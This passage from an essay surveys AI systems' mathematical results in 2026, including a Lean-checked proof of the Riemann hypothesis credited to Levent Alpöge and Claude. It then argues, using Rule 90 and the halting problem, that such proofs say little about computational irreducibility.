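AI systems also solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades:

| Date in 2026 | Result | Checks and status |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's model disproves Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | Other mathematicians have since built on it |
| July | Anthropic's Claude resolves the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials from 1939 | Verified by the next morning |
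| August | OpenAI releases ten results on long-standing problems | Some solve the problem, others make substantial progress |
| September | OpenAI's agents find a breakdown in a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids | Researchers found mismatches between the written and computer-checked versions, but no proof that the result is wrong |
| October | OpenAI releases 722 papers | Three withdrawn and 14 revised by the middle of the month |
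| November | Levent Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers from 1859 | Certified by computer within a day |

The May and August results come from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The July result comes from Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, and the next two come from Hindustan Times. October had fewer separate results than papers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, repeats a count of 377, most of which took a single prompt.

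The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines long and exists only in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups behind Lean and its mathematical library checked the proof with several independent programs. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, chose the approach, so the proof isn't an example of AI working alone. He says Claude then went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics.

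*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argued in August that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians. Its examples of AI's recent work included an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and three months later there was a verified proof. By October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) were writing in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models could produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help.

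Anyone who expected AI to stall on research mathematics was therefore wrong. The results are much weaker evidence that AI can predict elections or revolutions. A computer can check a proof in hours, so AI systems can try an enormous number of ideas and learn which ones work, whereas an election forecast can be checked only once, on election day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind these proofs doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

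### Why a proof doesn't test irreducibility

A proof is a shortcut that can replace an endless computation. For example, when Rule 90 starts from one black cell, the centre cell is white on every later row. Running the rule can never confirm this, because there is always another row to check, but a short proof can. On odd rows the centre is always white. On row 2*k* its value is the binomial coefficient C(2*k*, *k*) modulo 2. This coefficient is twice C(2*k* − 1, *k* − 1), so it is always even and the centre is white on these rows too.

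Each theorem that AI proved in 2026 had a shortcut of this kind. We can't learn from this record how many true statements have no shortcut, because statements that no one can find a proof for never appear in it. Mathematicians also prefer to work on problems that seem to have some structure.

Some provable statements must have extremely long proofs. Suppose that in a system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, every provable statement of *n* symbols had a proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols, where *f* is a function a computer can calculate. A program could then decide whether any statement is provable by checking every possible proof up to that length. No program can do this, for reasons closely related to the halting problem, so no such function exists.

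The results also fit Wolfram's picture better than one might expect. In *Implications for the Future of Mathematics*, he argued that raw computation underlies the mathematics people study, and that it keeps producing "irreducible surprises" and rarely obeys general laws. He returned to the subject in September 2026 with *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*. If he is right about raw computation, mathematicians have been working in pockets of reducibility, and an AI system that is very good at finding such pockets should be very good at mathematics.

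A real test would involve a process for which people have looked hard for a shortcut and failed, such as Rule 30's centre column. An AI system might find a fast method or prove that none exists. A proof would solve one of Wolfram's prize problems, and the limit would apply to the AI system as well as to everyone else.
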